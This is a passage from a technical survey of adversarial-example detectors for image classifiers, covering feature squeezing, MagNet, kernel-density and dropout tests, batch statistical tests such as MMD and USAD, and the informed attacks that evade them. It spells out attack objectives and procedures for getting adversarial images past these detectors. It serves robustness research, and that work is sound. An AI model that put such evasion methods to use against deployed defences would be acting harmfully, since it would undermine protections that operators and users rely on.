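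These results don't show how well the detector works on MNIST under an L-infinity limit of 0.3. EAD changed some pixels by more than 0.9. The iterated fast gradient attack also needed a limit of 0.9 to get every untargeted image past the detector, and Sharma and Chen concede that these digits were clearly distorted.

On CIFAR-10 the same attack got all 100 images through with a largest change of 0.070, or about 18 levels out of 255. That is more than twice the 8 levels that many CIFAR-10 experiments allow, although Sharma and Chen call the distortion minimal on the basis of sample pictures. An attacker who knows the squeezers can succeed with less distortion. He et al. reached 100% success at an L2 distortion of 0.60 on their version of the detector, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.42 to reach 96%. The comparison is only approximate because the classifiers and squeezers differed.

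Xu and colleagues published their paper a month before Sharma and Chen's, so it does not address the latter's results. Xu and colleagues' general argument that stronger perturbations make images unrecognisable applies to some of the MNIST results but is a weak objection to the CIFAR-10 ones.

### MagNet: a learned squeezer

Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen independently developed a similar check in *MagNet* (2017). Their squeezer is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter internal code and then rebuilds it. It trains only on benign images, so it should rebuild them accurately and other images less accurately.

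MagNet uses the autoencoder in three ways:

- It rejects an image if the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt copy, is too large.
- It compares the classifier's probabilities on the image and on the copy, and rejects the image if they diverge too much.
- It passes any image that it accepts through an autoencoder again, and the classifier labels the rebuilt copy instead of the original. This last component is the reformer.

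The second check is feature squeezing with a different measure of disagreement, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Meng and Chen found that probabilities close to 0 and 1 hid the disagreement, so they divide the logits by a constant T greater than 1 before the softmax to make the probabilities less extreme. The reformer addresses a gap in feature squeezing because it may be able to repair perturbations that are too small to detect. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the detector as handling large perturbations and the reformer as handling small ones.

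Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with their own method, feature squeezing, at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, MagNet detected 95.6% of successful attacks and feature squeezing detected 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, MagNet detected 50.5% and feature squeezing 61.9%. Feature squeezing's detection rate depends heavily on the false positive rate allowed, since on CIFAR-10 it had detected 84.5% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 4.9%.

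Meng and Chen accept that MagNet becomes less accurate when the attacker knows its parameters. They designed it for a partly informed attacker. The defender trains many autoencoders, penalizing them for being too alike, and picks one at random for each session or even each image. This works only if adversarial examples made against one autoencoder rarely transfer to another.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that they do transfer. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used, and minimised

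‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ is the j-th reformer, and ℓ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss, with κ = 1, computed on the classifier's output for the rebuilt image. Dⱼ is the j-th detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold, so the last term is zero once the image passes every local detector. The attackers set their local thresholds to reject 1% of benign images, while the real defender rejected 0.1%, so an image that passed the local detectors would probably pass the real ones.

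The targeted attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images at a mean L2 distortion of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image at a mean distortion of 0.45, compared with 0.30. Keeping the weights secret therefore made the attacker use 37% more distortion on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10, but stopped almost no attacks.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, a repair network similar to MagNet's reformer, on every image. Their attack made the repair step enlarge the perturbation, so the images' average distance from the originals rose from 4.3 before repair to 5.8 after it.

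MagNet is also less effective against some attackers who don't know it is in use. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites results from this setting, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which MagNet worked less well against EAD's L1-based examples than against L2 attacks. Feature squeezing was also less effective against EAD on MNIST, so using a learned squeezer doesn't avoid the problem.

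### Comparing several versions of a model

A prediction-consistency check can also keep the image fixed and vary the model. The defender might compare the classifier's predictions with those of a compressed copy, or with those of copies in which dropout has switched off random units. An adversarial example made for one version may not fool the others. But such examples often transfer between models, and an attacker who knows about the check can optimise against all the versions at once.

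To make the classifiers differ more, Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné combined one generalist with a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the classes. For every class, one specialist covers the classes its images are most often mistaken for after an FGSM attack, and another covers the rest. If few of the classifiers agree on a label, the system treats the image as adversarial.

He et al. attacked this system on MNIST using the sum of the Carlini-Wagner losses for the generalist and every specialist that could predict the target class. The attack succeeded on every image, and all of these classifiers predicted the target class. The mean L2 distortion was 2.50, which is 81% higher than for a single classifier.

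They also combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10, including the sub-network of Metzen and colleagues, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Evading all three required a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 to fool the unprotected classifier. The combination added so little partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Of the examples made to evade Metzen and colleagues' detector, 92% also evaded a detector based on how densely benign images surround an input, and 51% evaded one trained directly on pixels.

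In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a check of this type, a verifier whose second model trains against an informed attacker. In their own adaptive tests on CIFAR-10, the system accepted 57% of successful PGD examples and 96% of those from the L2 attack. Fixed squeezers have no such training step, so they cannot adapt to an attack that still works after squeezing.

### Feature squeezing among eight detectors

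Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested eight detectors on four data sets against the same attacks. The attackers did not know about the detectors. The table shows average detection rates and false positive rates, in per cent, for attacks that used the classifier's gradients. The detection rates count only attacks that fooled the classifier. NIC is the layer-by-layer check of Ma and colleagues, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

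| Data set | Feature squeezing | False positives | MagNet | False positives | NIC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 | 5.3 | 78.7 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 0.8 | 78.7 | 10.1 |
| SVHN | 35.1 | 5.1 | 40.4 | 0.5 | 85.7 | 10.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 100 | 10.1 |

Feature squeezing ranked second of the eight detectors on MNIST, but sixth on CIFAR-10 and seventh on SVHN. The ranking is unfair to it in some respects, because NIC raised twice as many false alarms as feature squeezing and several other detectors were trained on attacked images. The ranking is even less fair to MagNet, because Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only its reconstruction-error check, without the comparison of predictions or the reformer.

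The average of 43.9% on CIFAR-10 is about half of what Xu and colleagues reported, mainly because the attacks were different. Eight of the 11 attacks in their test were targeted. Aldahdooh and colleagues used only untargeted attacks, and 10 of their 18 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of BIM or PGD.

The weakness is clearest against PGD. With an L-infinity budget of 8 levels out of 255, feature squeezing caught 8.2% of the successful CIFAR-10 examples. With 16 levels it caught 0.2%, less than the 5.1% of benign images it rejected. PGD had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that squeezing changed their predictions less than those of benign images.

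Feature squeezing caught 84.2% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from HopSkipJump, an attack that submits images and uses the returned labels to find the decision boundary and stay near it. It caught only 22.5% of images that an attacker had shifted and rotated until the classifier failed. Rounding or smoothing a rotated image leaves it rotated, so the classifier often makes the same mistake before and after compression.

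## Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues measured all their rates against attackers who did not know about the detector. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had already shown that such rates are a poor guide to how a detector performs against an attacker who knows about it. They attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any, using the same methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the inventors had not released their code.

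Two of the ten detectors partly resemble SafetyNet and feature squeezing, which were not among the ten. One compares late-layer outputs using a Gaussian kernel, as SafetyNet does, and the other smooths the image, as a squeezer does.

Carlini and Wagner used the targeted version of their own L2 attack throughout. On an undefended MNIST network, it needed a mean distortion of 2.05. They tested each detector against the unaware attacker first and then the informed one. Testing a partly informed attacker is informative only if the detector stops the unaware attacker but fails against the informed one, because otherwise the first two tests already determine the result.

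### Joining the classifier and the detector

An informed attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner turned this into an ordinary attack on one network by adding an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier's N classes. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. The joined function G has the scores

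G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class

Suppose two ordinary classes have logits 4 and 6, and the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra class scores 1.5 · 6 = 9, the highest of the three, so the system rejects the image. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the extra class scores 0.5 · 6 = 3, so the system accepts the image and assigns it to the class with logit 6.

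The attacker can now run the Carlini-Wagner attack on G unchanged. If the target is the class with logit 6, the loss in the rejected case is 9 − 6 = 3, and it reaches zero when the detector's logit falls to zero. The construction requires the largest class logit to be positive, as it usually is. If that logit were −2, a detector logit of 0.5 would give the extra class −3, and G would accept an image that the real detector rejects.

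Carlini and Wagner kept G mostly linear, and used logits in their attack, so that a single constant c could balance the loss against the distortion. In G, lowering the detector's logit by one unit lowers the extra class's score by the largest class logit, however confident the detector is. A single c would not work with the detector's probability, which changes by 0.25 per unit of logit at a logit of 0 but by only 0.00005 at a logit of 10. A value of c large enough to move a confident detector would be thousands of times too large near the threshold.

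### Detectors that are neural networks

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, attacked its training images, and trained a new classifier that assigns all the attacked images to an extra class. On MNIST, the new classifier detected over 99% of FGSM examples and 84% of those from JSMA, the older L0 attack. Accuracy on benign digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

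Carlini and Wagner trained the same system on examples from their own attack. It detected 98.5% of new examples from an unaware attacker and correctly labelled half of the rest. The informed attacker did not need G, because the extra class was already part of the network. This attack succeeded on every image and raised the mean distortion by 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, but add that these attacks need more computation. That is not much protection, since the Carlini-Wagner attack took about ten seconds per image in Xu and colleagues' tests.

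Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell benign from attacked images. On MNIST, it was 98% accurate against the unaware attacker, but the attack on G always succeeded, at a distortion of 2.31. Neither group had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks by the unaware attacker meant rejecting 40% of benign images. Secrecy did not help Grosse and colleagues' system either. An attacker who trained a copy of it on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than a similar transfer attack on undefended networks.

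The sub-network of Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's internal layers, was the only one of the three designed for CIFAR-10. It detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train had an 81% true positive rate and a 28% false positive rate. They found the training very sensitive to its settings, so Metzen and colleagues might have trained a somewhat better one.

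The informed attack on G evaded this detector too. The mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still a typical change of one level out of 255 per pixel value. In a transfer test that Carlini and Wagner report for MNIST, 84% of the examples made against one detector evaded another trained on different data. Raising the margin κ increased this to 98% but also increased distortion by 28%.

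Carlini and Wagner trained the sub-network on a fixed set of attacked images. Their result therefore does not cover Metzen and colleagues' main defense against this kind of attack, which was to retrain the sub-network against an informed attacker.

### Principal components and the borders of MNIST

Three of the ten detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its position along a new set of axes. The first axis is the direction in which the training images vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so PCA gives 784 axes. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images take unusually large values on the last axes, along which natural images hardly vary.

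Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and then looked for the cause. The creators of MNIST centred each digit on a larger grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 axes consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An attacker who does not know about the detector changes border pixels along with all the others, and even a tiny change there is enormous by comparison, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was black. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and on them the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

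Arjun Nitin Bhagoji and colleagues used PCA to restrict the attacker. Their classifier receives only the first K principal components, so changes to the others have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, with K between 9 and 784. The most robust one kept 25 components, and attacking it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the same network with all 784. But this network was fully connected, so it did not use the layout of the pixels. Almost any undefended convolutional network was more robust and more accurate. When Carlini and Wagner put the same restriction in front of a convolutional network, it gave no benefit.

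These attacks also defeat Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, since they change only the first K components and leave the last ones as they were.

Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the classifier's internal layers instead of the pixels. Their detector is a cascade in which each stage examines one layer, and an image passes only if every stage accepts it. On ImageNet, against an early optimisation-based attack, they reported that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false positives. False positives accumulate across stages, so if each of five stages independently rejected 37% of benign images, together they would reject 90%. The full cascades rejected 92% of benign images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

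### Kernel density and mean blur

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that an attack pushes an image away from its own class and toward the wrong one, but not all the way to where that class's genuine images lie. Their kernel-density detector measures how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class t:

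density(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images s in class t, |Xₜ| is the number of those images, and φ gives the outputs of the last hidden layer. The detector rejects an image if its density is too low. Feinman and colleagues recognised that this would miss an adversarial image very close to genuine members of the wrong class, so they combined the density score with the dropout test described below. The combined scores had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST.

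Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. The attack had moved the image closer to the training images of the wrong class than the original was to those of its own class, so rejecting images with low density could not work.

The detector did work against the unaware attacker on MNIST. For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner added to the loss the term

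max(−log density(x′) − ε, 0)

where ε is the median of −log density over the training images (here ε is not a perturbation budget). The term is zero once x′ has a higher density than half of the training images. They first ran the ordinary attack and then used its result as the starting point for the full objective, which allowed a different c for each stage. The mean distortion was 3.81, or 86% more than without a defence, and at that level people begin to notice the changes.

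Carlini and Wagner computed the density from 100 randomly chosen training images at a time. The attack needed no more distortion when they used only images the defender had not trained on, so the attacker did not need the defender's data. They attribute the detector's relative success on MNIST to its similarity to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and note that Gaussian-kernel methods had already made MNIST harder to attack.

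The mean-blur defence, also from Li and Li, replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it before classification. It undid 80% of the unaware attacker's examples when these were only just misclassified. An attacker unaware of the blur needed three times the distortion to get past it. But averaging is a fixed linear operation, equivalent to an extra convolutional layer at the start of the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier as one network. This attack needed no more distortion than one on the classifier without the blur. He et al. found much the same for median filtering, which is harder to differentiate.

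### Disagreement under dropout

Feinman and colleagues' other detector was the strongest of the ten. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network, usually during training to prevent overfitting. The detector leaves it on at test time, runs the image through the network L times with different units missing, and measures how much the predictions vary:

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

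Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. U is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Suppose that 29 of 30 runs put all the probability on "7" and one puts it all on "1". The first term is 1, the second is (29/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.936, and U is 0.064. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, so one run in 30 that puts all the probability on a different class is enough for the detector to reject the image.

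With that threshold, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with fewer than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of the unaware attacker's Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, whereas detectors usually do better on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner first built the informed attack with the same kind of joined function as before, replacing the detector's logit with U(x) − τ, where τ is the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They attributed this to U, which depends on probabilities rather than logits. Its gradient varies so much in size that no single value of c works throughout the search.

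They then dropped the joined function, fixed K random choices of missing units to get K ordinary networks, and minimised the sum of the usual Carlini-Wagner losses over them. This objective does not contain U, but an image that gets the target label from enough different networks will probably get the same label from a new random one, which makes U small. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distortion was 3.68 on MNIST, 80% more than without a defence, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, five times as much as without one.

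Kernel density had required slightly more distortion on MNIST but did not work at all on CIFAR-10. A distortion of 1.1 on a CIFAR-10 image typically changes pixel values by about five levels out of 255, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible. Even so, they considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

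The attacker has to distort the image more because it must fool networks it was not made for, as in a transfer attack. Carlini and Wagner estimate that on CIFAR-10, examples that transfer need about four times the distortion of those that don't. Keeping the classifier's parameters secret therefore adds little further protection. On MNIST, 90% of the examples made against one network also fooled another trained on different data, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

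### Failed attacks as evidence

Dropout caught 60% of informed attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. It caught fewer in the second, although only the attacker's loss had changed. A failed attack therefore shows only that one search found no adversarial examples, and another search may find many, whereas a successful attack proves that they exist at the distortion it used.

Carlini and Wagner's distortion figures also depend on the strength of their attacks. Their attack needed a distortion of 1.1 for dropout, but another attack might need less. The ranking of the ten detectors therefore partly reflects how well Carlini and Wagner attacked each one. Their claim that every detector they attacked with full knowledge could be evaded doesn't have this problem, because a stronger attack could only reinforce it.

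The choice of attack also affects a study's results when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The Metzen sub-network's detection rate fell from 99% to 81%, with many false alarms, only because the attack was better. Carlini and Wagner say that weak attacks give a biased view of a defence.

### Rules for testing a detector

Most of the seven papers followed none of the rules that Carlini and Wagner recommend:

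- Test against strong iterative attacks. FGSM and JSMA are acceptable only as a first check.
- Test against an informed attacker. Build a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and minimise it with a strong attack.
- Report true and false positive rates rather than accuracy alone. The minimum is the true positive rate at 1% false positives, and a full ROC curve is better.
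- Test on more than MNIST. Detectors with results only on MNIST usually failed on CIFAR-10, sometimes even against FGSM.
- Release the code.

The rule about informed attackers is the hardest to satisfy, because a detector's inventors have to try to break their own work and have little reason to continue once an attack fails. Releasing the code partly compensates for this, because other researchers can keep trying. Hashemi and colleagues, by contrast, could attack only their own reconstruction of SafetyNet.

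A false positive rate of 1% is also lenient for many uses. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 85% of attacks at that rate raises about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

### Testing a batch of images

Unlike the other nine, the tenth detector, from Grosse and colleagues, tests whether a whole set of images contains adversarial examples, by checking whether it comes from the same distribution as a set of known benign images. They state that this test cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, which is why they also proposed the extra class.

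Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between the two sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random images from the benign set, y and y′ are random images from the suspect set, E denotes an average, and k is a measure of similarity such as a Gaussian kernel. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set and 0.4 between the sets, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the expected value of MMD² is zero.

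A permutation test decides whether the measured value is too large to be chance. It pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the MMD for each split. The test rejects the suspect set if the MMD of the original split is among the highest 5%. If both sets come from the same source, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so this happens only 5% of the time, which is the false positive rate per set.

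On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' statistical test needed 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples for reliable detection. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, and the test found no difference with 100 images on MNIST or even with 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They argued that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) made such a modification in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and gave three reasons for it. A Gaussian kernel applied to pixels measures the similarity of two images poorly. Earlier researchers had not tuned the kernel's width. The permutation test also assumes that images are independent, but adversarial images may not be, for example when an attacker makes several from the same photograph.

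Their version measures similarity mainly with the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, where attacked images look quite different from natural ones. It tunes the kernel on part of the incoming batch to maximise the chance of detection, and replaces the random splits with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence. With batches of 500 images, this test had the highest detection rate of those they compared under all six attacks, including Carlini-Wagner.

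Gao and colleagues also tried an informed attack. It did not evade the test, but their results suggest that it was poorly optimized. An attack that only tried to lower the test's score fooled the classifier on 89% of images. Adding a term to raise the classifier's loss should have increased that share, but it fell to 61%. The attack was also limited to a version of the test with a fixed kernel, because the defender tunes the real kernel after the images arrive.

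Yigitcan Kaya and colleagues later developed a more thorough attack on batch tests. It minimises the statistical distance between adversarial and natural images at every layer of the network at once, because examples that look normal at one layer may not at another. According to the 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, the attack evaded four detectors of adversarial examples, two tests for changes in a data set and one detector of unfamiliar inputs.

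### USAD

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average position of the features, whereas adversarial images often differ in how widely the features spread. Their test combines two measures computed from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

Variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the benign set and 0.5 in the incoming batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and VD is the squared difference, 0.01.

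Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how stable each image's features are. It adds random noise to the image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and uses an MMD to compare these patterns across the two sets. Adversarial images are assumed to lie near decision boundaries, so noise should disturb their features more. USAD weights the two measures according to how they vary and correlate on benign images, and applies a permutation test to the result.

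The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches that each test flagged when every image was adversarial, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The false positive rate is about 5%. In the informed attacks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to raise the classifier's loss and lower the targeted test's score.

| Test | Attacker | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | unaware | 29 | 49 | 83 |
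| USAD | unaware | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VD alone | informed | 19 | 33 | 61 |
| PCD alone | informed | 39 | 71 | 91 |
| USAD | informed | 82 | 99.8 | 100 |

The improvement against unaware attackers is large, and it shows that adversarial and natural images can have measurable statistical differences. The results against informed attackers are less secure. When Zhou and colleagues switched from PGD to an informed version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, USAD's detection rate on batches of 50 fell from 100% to 44.8%. Part of the drop comes from the smaller changes that this attack makes, with a mean L2 distortion of 0.072. VD alone flagged only 45% of batches even from a Carlini-Wagner attack that ignored it. A more carefully tuned informed attack might do better, because Zhou and colleagues fixed the weight on fooling the classifier at 0.01, whereas the original attack searches for the best value.

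In the same test, PFD, a recent detector for single images, caught none of the adversarial examples. USAD had 50 adversarial images to base each decision on and PFD had one, so the comparison favours USAD less than it appears to.

The batch results also depend on how much of the batch is adversarial. Zhou and colleagues mixed PGD examples with benign images at a budget of 8/255. The percentage of batches that USAD flagged was as follows:

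| Adversarial share | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 89 | 96 |
| 5% | 15 | 32 | 40 |
| 2% | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 1% | 4 | 6 | 7 |

When adversarial images made up 1% of the batch, the detection rate was close to the false positive rate, because Zhou and colleagues rounded down, leaving no adversarial images in the batch of 50. Detection improved only slowly as batches grew, perhaps because the benign reference set stayed at 100 images.

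Batch testing also raises false alarms. A service that handles a million images a day has 20,000 batches of 50, and at a 5% false positive rate the test would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. Those batches contain 50,000 images, as many as a single-image detector would flag at the same rate. The operator would need another way to find the adversarial images within a flagged batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking images by how much each contributes to the score, but their guarantee on false positives does not cover this ranking.

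The guarantee also assumes that benign traffic resembles the reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs in the same ten classes, PCD flagged 7.8% of benign batches and VD flagged 9.8%. With thresholds raised so that only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, the detectors still caught over 99% of unaware PGD attacks, so an operator can allow for a small, known shift. A new camera or a change of season could cause a larger shift. USAD also uses the ordinary permutation test, without Gao and colleagues' correction for dependence, so a user who uploads 50 photographs of the same dog might trigger an alarm.

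These tests suit an operator who expects many adversarial images from one source, such as a client searching for a weakness by trial and error or a supplier of contaminated training data. Testing each client's images separately would prevent other clients' images from lowering the share of adversarial ones. But a client can still lower that share to 2% by sending 49 ordinary photographs with each adversarial image.

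## Later detectors and the orthogonal gradient attack

Researchers tested their defences more carefully after 2017. In that year almost no paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack; by 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer defences were any stronger. They picked thirteen from recent machine-learning conferences, including four detectors, each illustrating a different idea, and attacked them with well-known techniques. All thirteen were weaker than their inventors had claimed, and the inventors of twelve replied to confirm the results.

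### How logits shift under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a prediction-consistency check that adds random noise to an image instead of squeezing it. Let y be the class that the classifier predicts and i any other class, and call Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ the lead of y over i. For each i, the detector computes

shiftᵢ(x) = lead(x) − average of lead(x + δ)

over many draws of the noise δ. It rescales each shift by what is normal for that pair of classes, and rejects the image if any shift passes its threshold.

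Roth and colleagues expected larger shifts in attacked images because an attack fits its changes to the exact pixels of one image. Adding noise partly undoes those changes, and the logits move back towards the true class. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat has a logit of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", so "dog" leads by 4. If the average logits under noise are 9 and 10, the lead becomes −1, a shift of 5. An unattacked photograph of a dog whose lead over "cat" falls from 8 to 7 has a shift of only 1. The shifts also give some indication of the true class, so the system can correct a label as well as reject an image.

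On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with a false positive rate below 1%. The system labelled 92% of the attacked images correctly. Roth and colleagues claimed that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it. Their informed attack, which seldom succeeded, combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for the wide ResNet that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked.

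These attacks optimised the wrong objective. An image passes only if its lead is ordinary in size and stays about the same under noise. Carlini-Wagner examples have a small lead, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise reverses it. PGD makes the lead as large as possible, and noise then removes much of it. EOT keeps the wrong label under noise but does not limit the lead, which can fall from 30 to 15, a shift of 15, without changing the label.

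Tramèr and colleagues therefore made the attacked image imitate a benign one. They picked a benign image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in its more compute-intensive version with ten kinds of noise. Applying EOT to the same objective reduced the detection rate to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejects benign images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack. The noise test might do better with an adversarially trained classifier, because its logits are hard to match, but this question remains open.

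### Two criteria that should conflict

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined two tests that should pull an attacker in opposite directions:

- The noise test adds Gaussian noise and rejects the image if the class probabilities change too much.
- The steps test runs a gradient attack on the incoming image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps.

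Benign images usually pass both the noise test and the steps test. Random noise rarely changes their labels, but a gradient attack changes them quickly because a decision boundary is close by in a few directions. An attacked image that has just crossed the boundary should fail the noise test. If the attacker pushes it far enough to withstand noise, it should be too far from the boundary to pass the steps test.

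Yu and colleagues built an informed attack that minimises the sum of four losses, one for the wrong label, one for the noise test and two for versions of the steps test. The table gives the percentage of PGD-based attacks that each test detected on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, which often leaves visible distortion. The learning rate controls the size of the attacker's steps.

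| Learning rate | Noise test | Steps test | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.03 | 13.2 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 72.4 | 61.2 |

The attack tended to fail the noise test with small steps and the steps test with larger ones. Yu and colleagues concluded that the two goals are mutually exclusive. They made modest claims for the detector, whose worst detection rate at 10% false positives was 26% on ImageNet and 19% on CIFAR-10. Checking one genuine image took about five seconds.

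For comparison, they also ran an informed attack on feature squeezing, using BPDA for the squeezers that have no gradient. At a 10% false-positive rate, feature squeezing's detection rate on ImageNet fell from 74% against unaware attackers to 0.2% or less against the informed attack. Earlier informed attacks on feature squeezing by He and colleagues had covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. The large budget favoured the attacker, but a rate this close to zero suggests that squeezing is unlikely to detect many informed attacks on full-size photographs.

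Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one search could reduce four losses at once, and they checked the code after seeing an odd result. In one setting, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with a cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss based on logits, although the two normally differ by a few points. The gap arose because Yu and colleagues' version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that can be close to 1 near a decision boundary and below 10⁻⁵ for a confident prediction. Yu and colleagues replied that this was intentional. The steps test used the same code, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made a stronger detector.

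Their own attack does not use the detector's gradient at all:

1. Run ordinary PGD for 100 steps to get an adversarial example x′ with high confidence.
2. Consider the mixtures αx′ + (1 − α)x, which lie on the straight line between the original image and x′.
3. Search for a value of α that passes both tests. If the mixture withstands noise but is too far from the boundary, move it closer. If it is close enough but fails the noise test, move it away.
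4. If it fails both tests, start again with a new x′.

This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections, under the limits Yu and colleagues had set. An adversarial image can meet both criteria, as benign images do, even though the criteria conflicted for one optimiser.

### One robust detector per class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to score genuine dogs high and everything else low. During training, PGD alters images of other classes to raise their "dog" score as far as the perturbation budget allows. The method is called asymmetrical because the genuine dog images are left unaltered.

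The detectors can be used in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative system has no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

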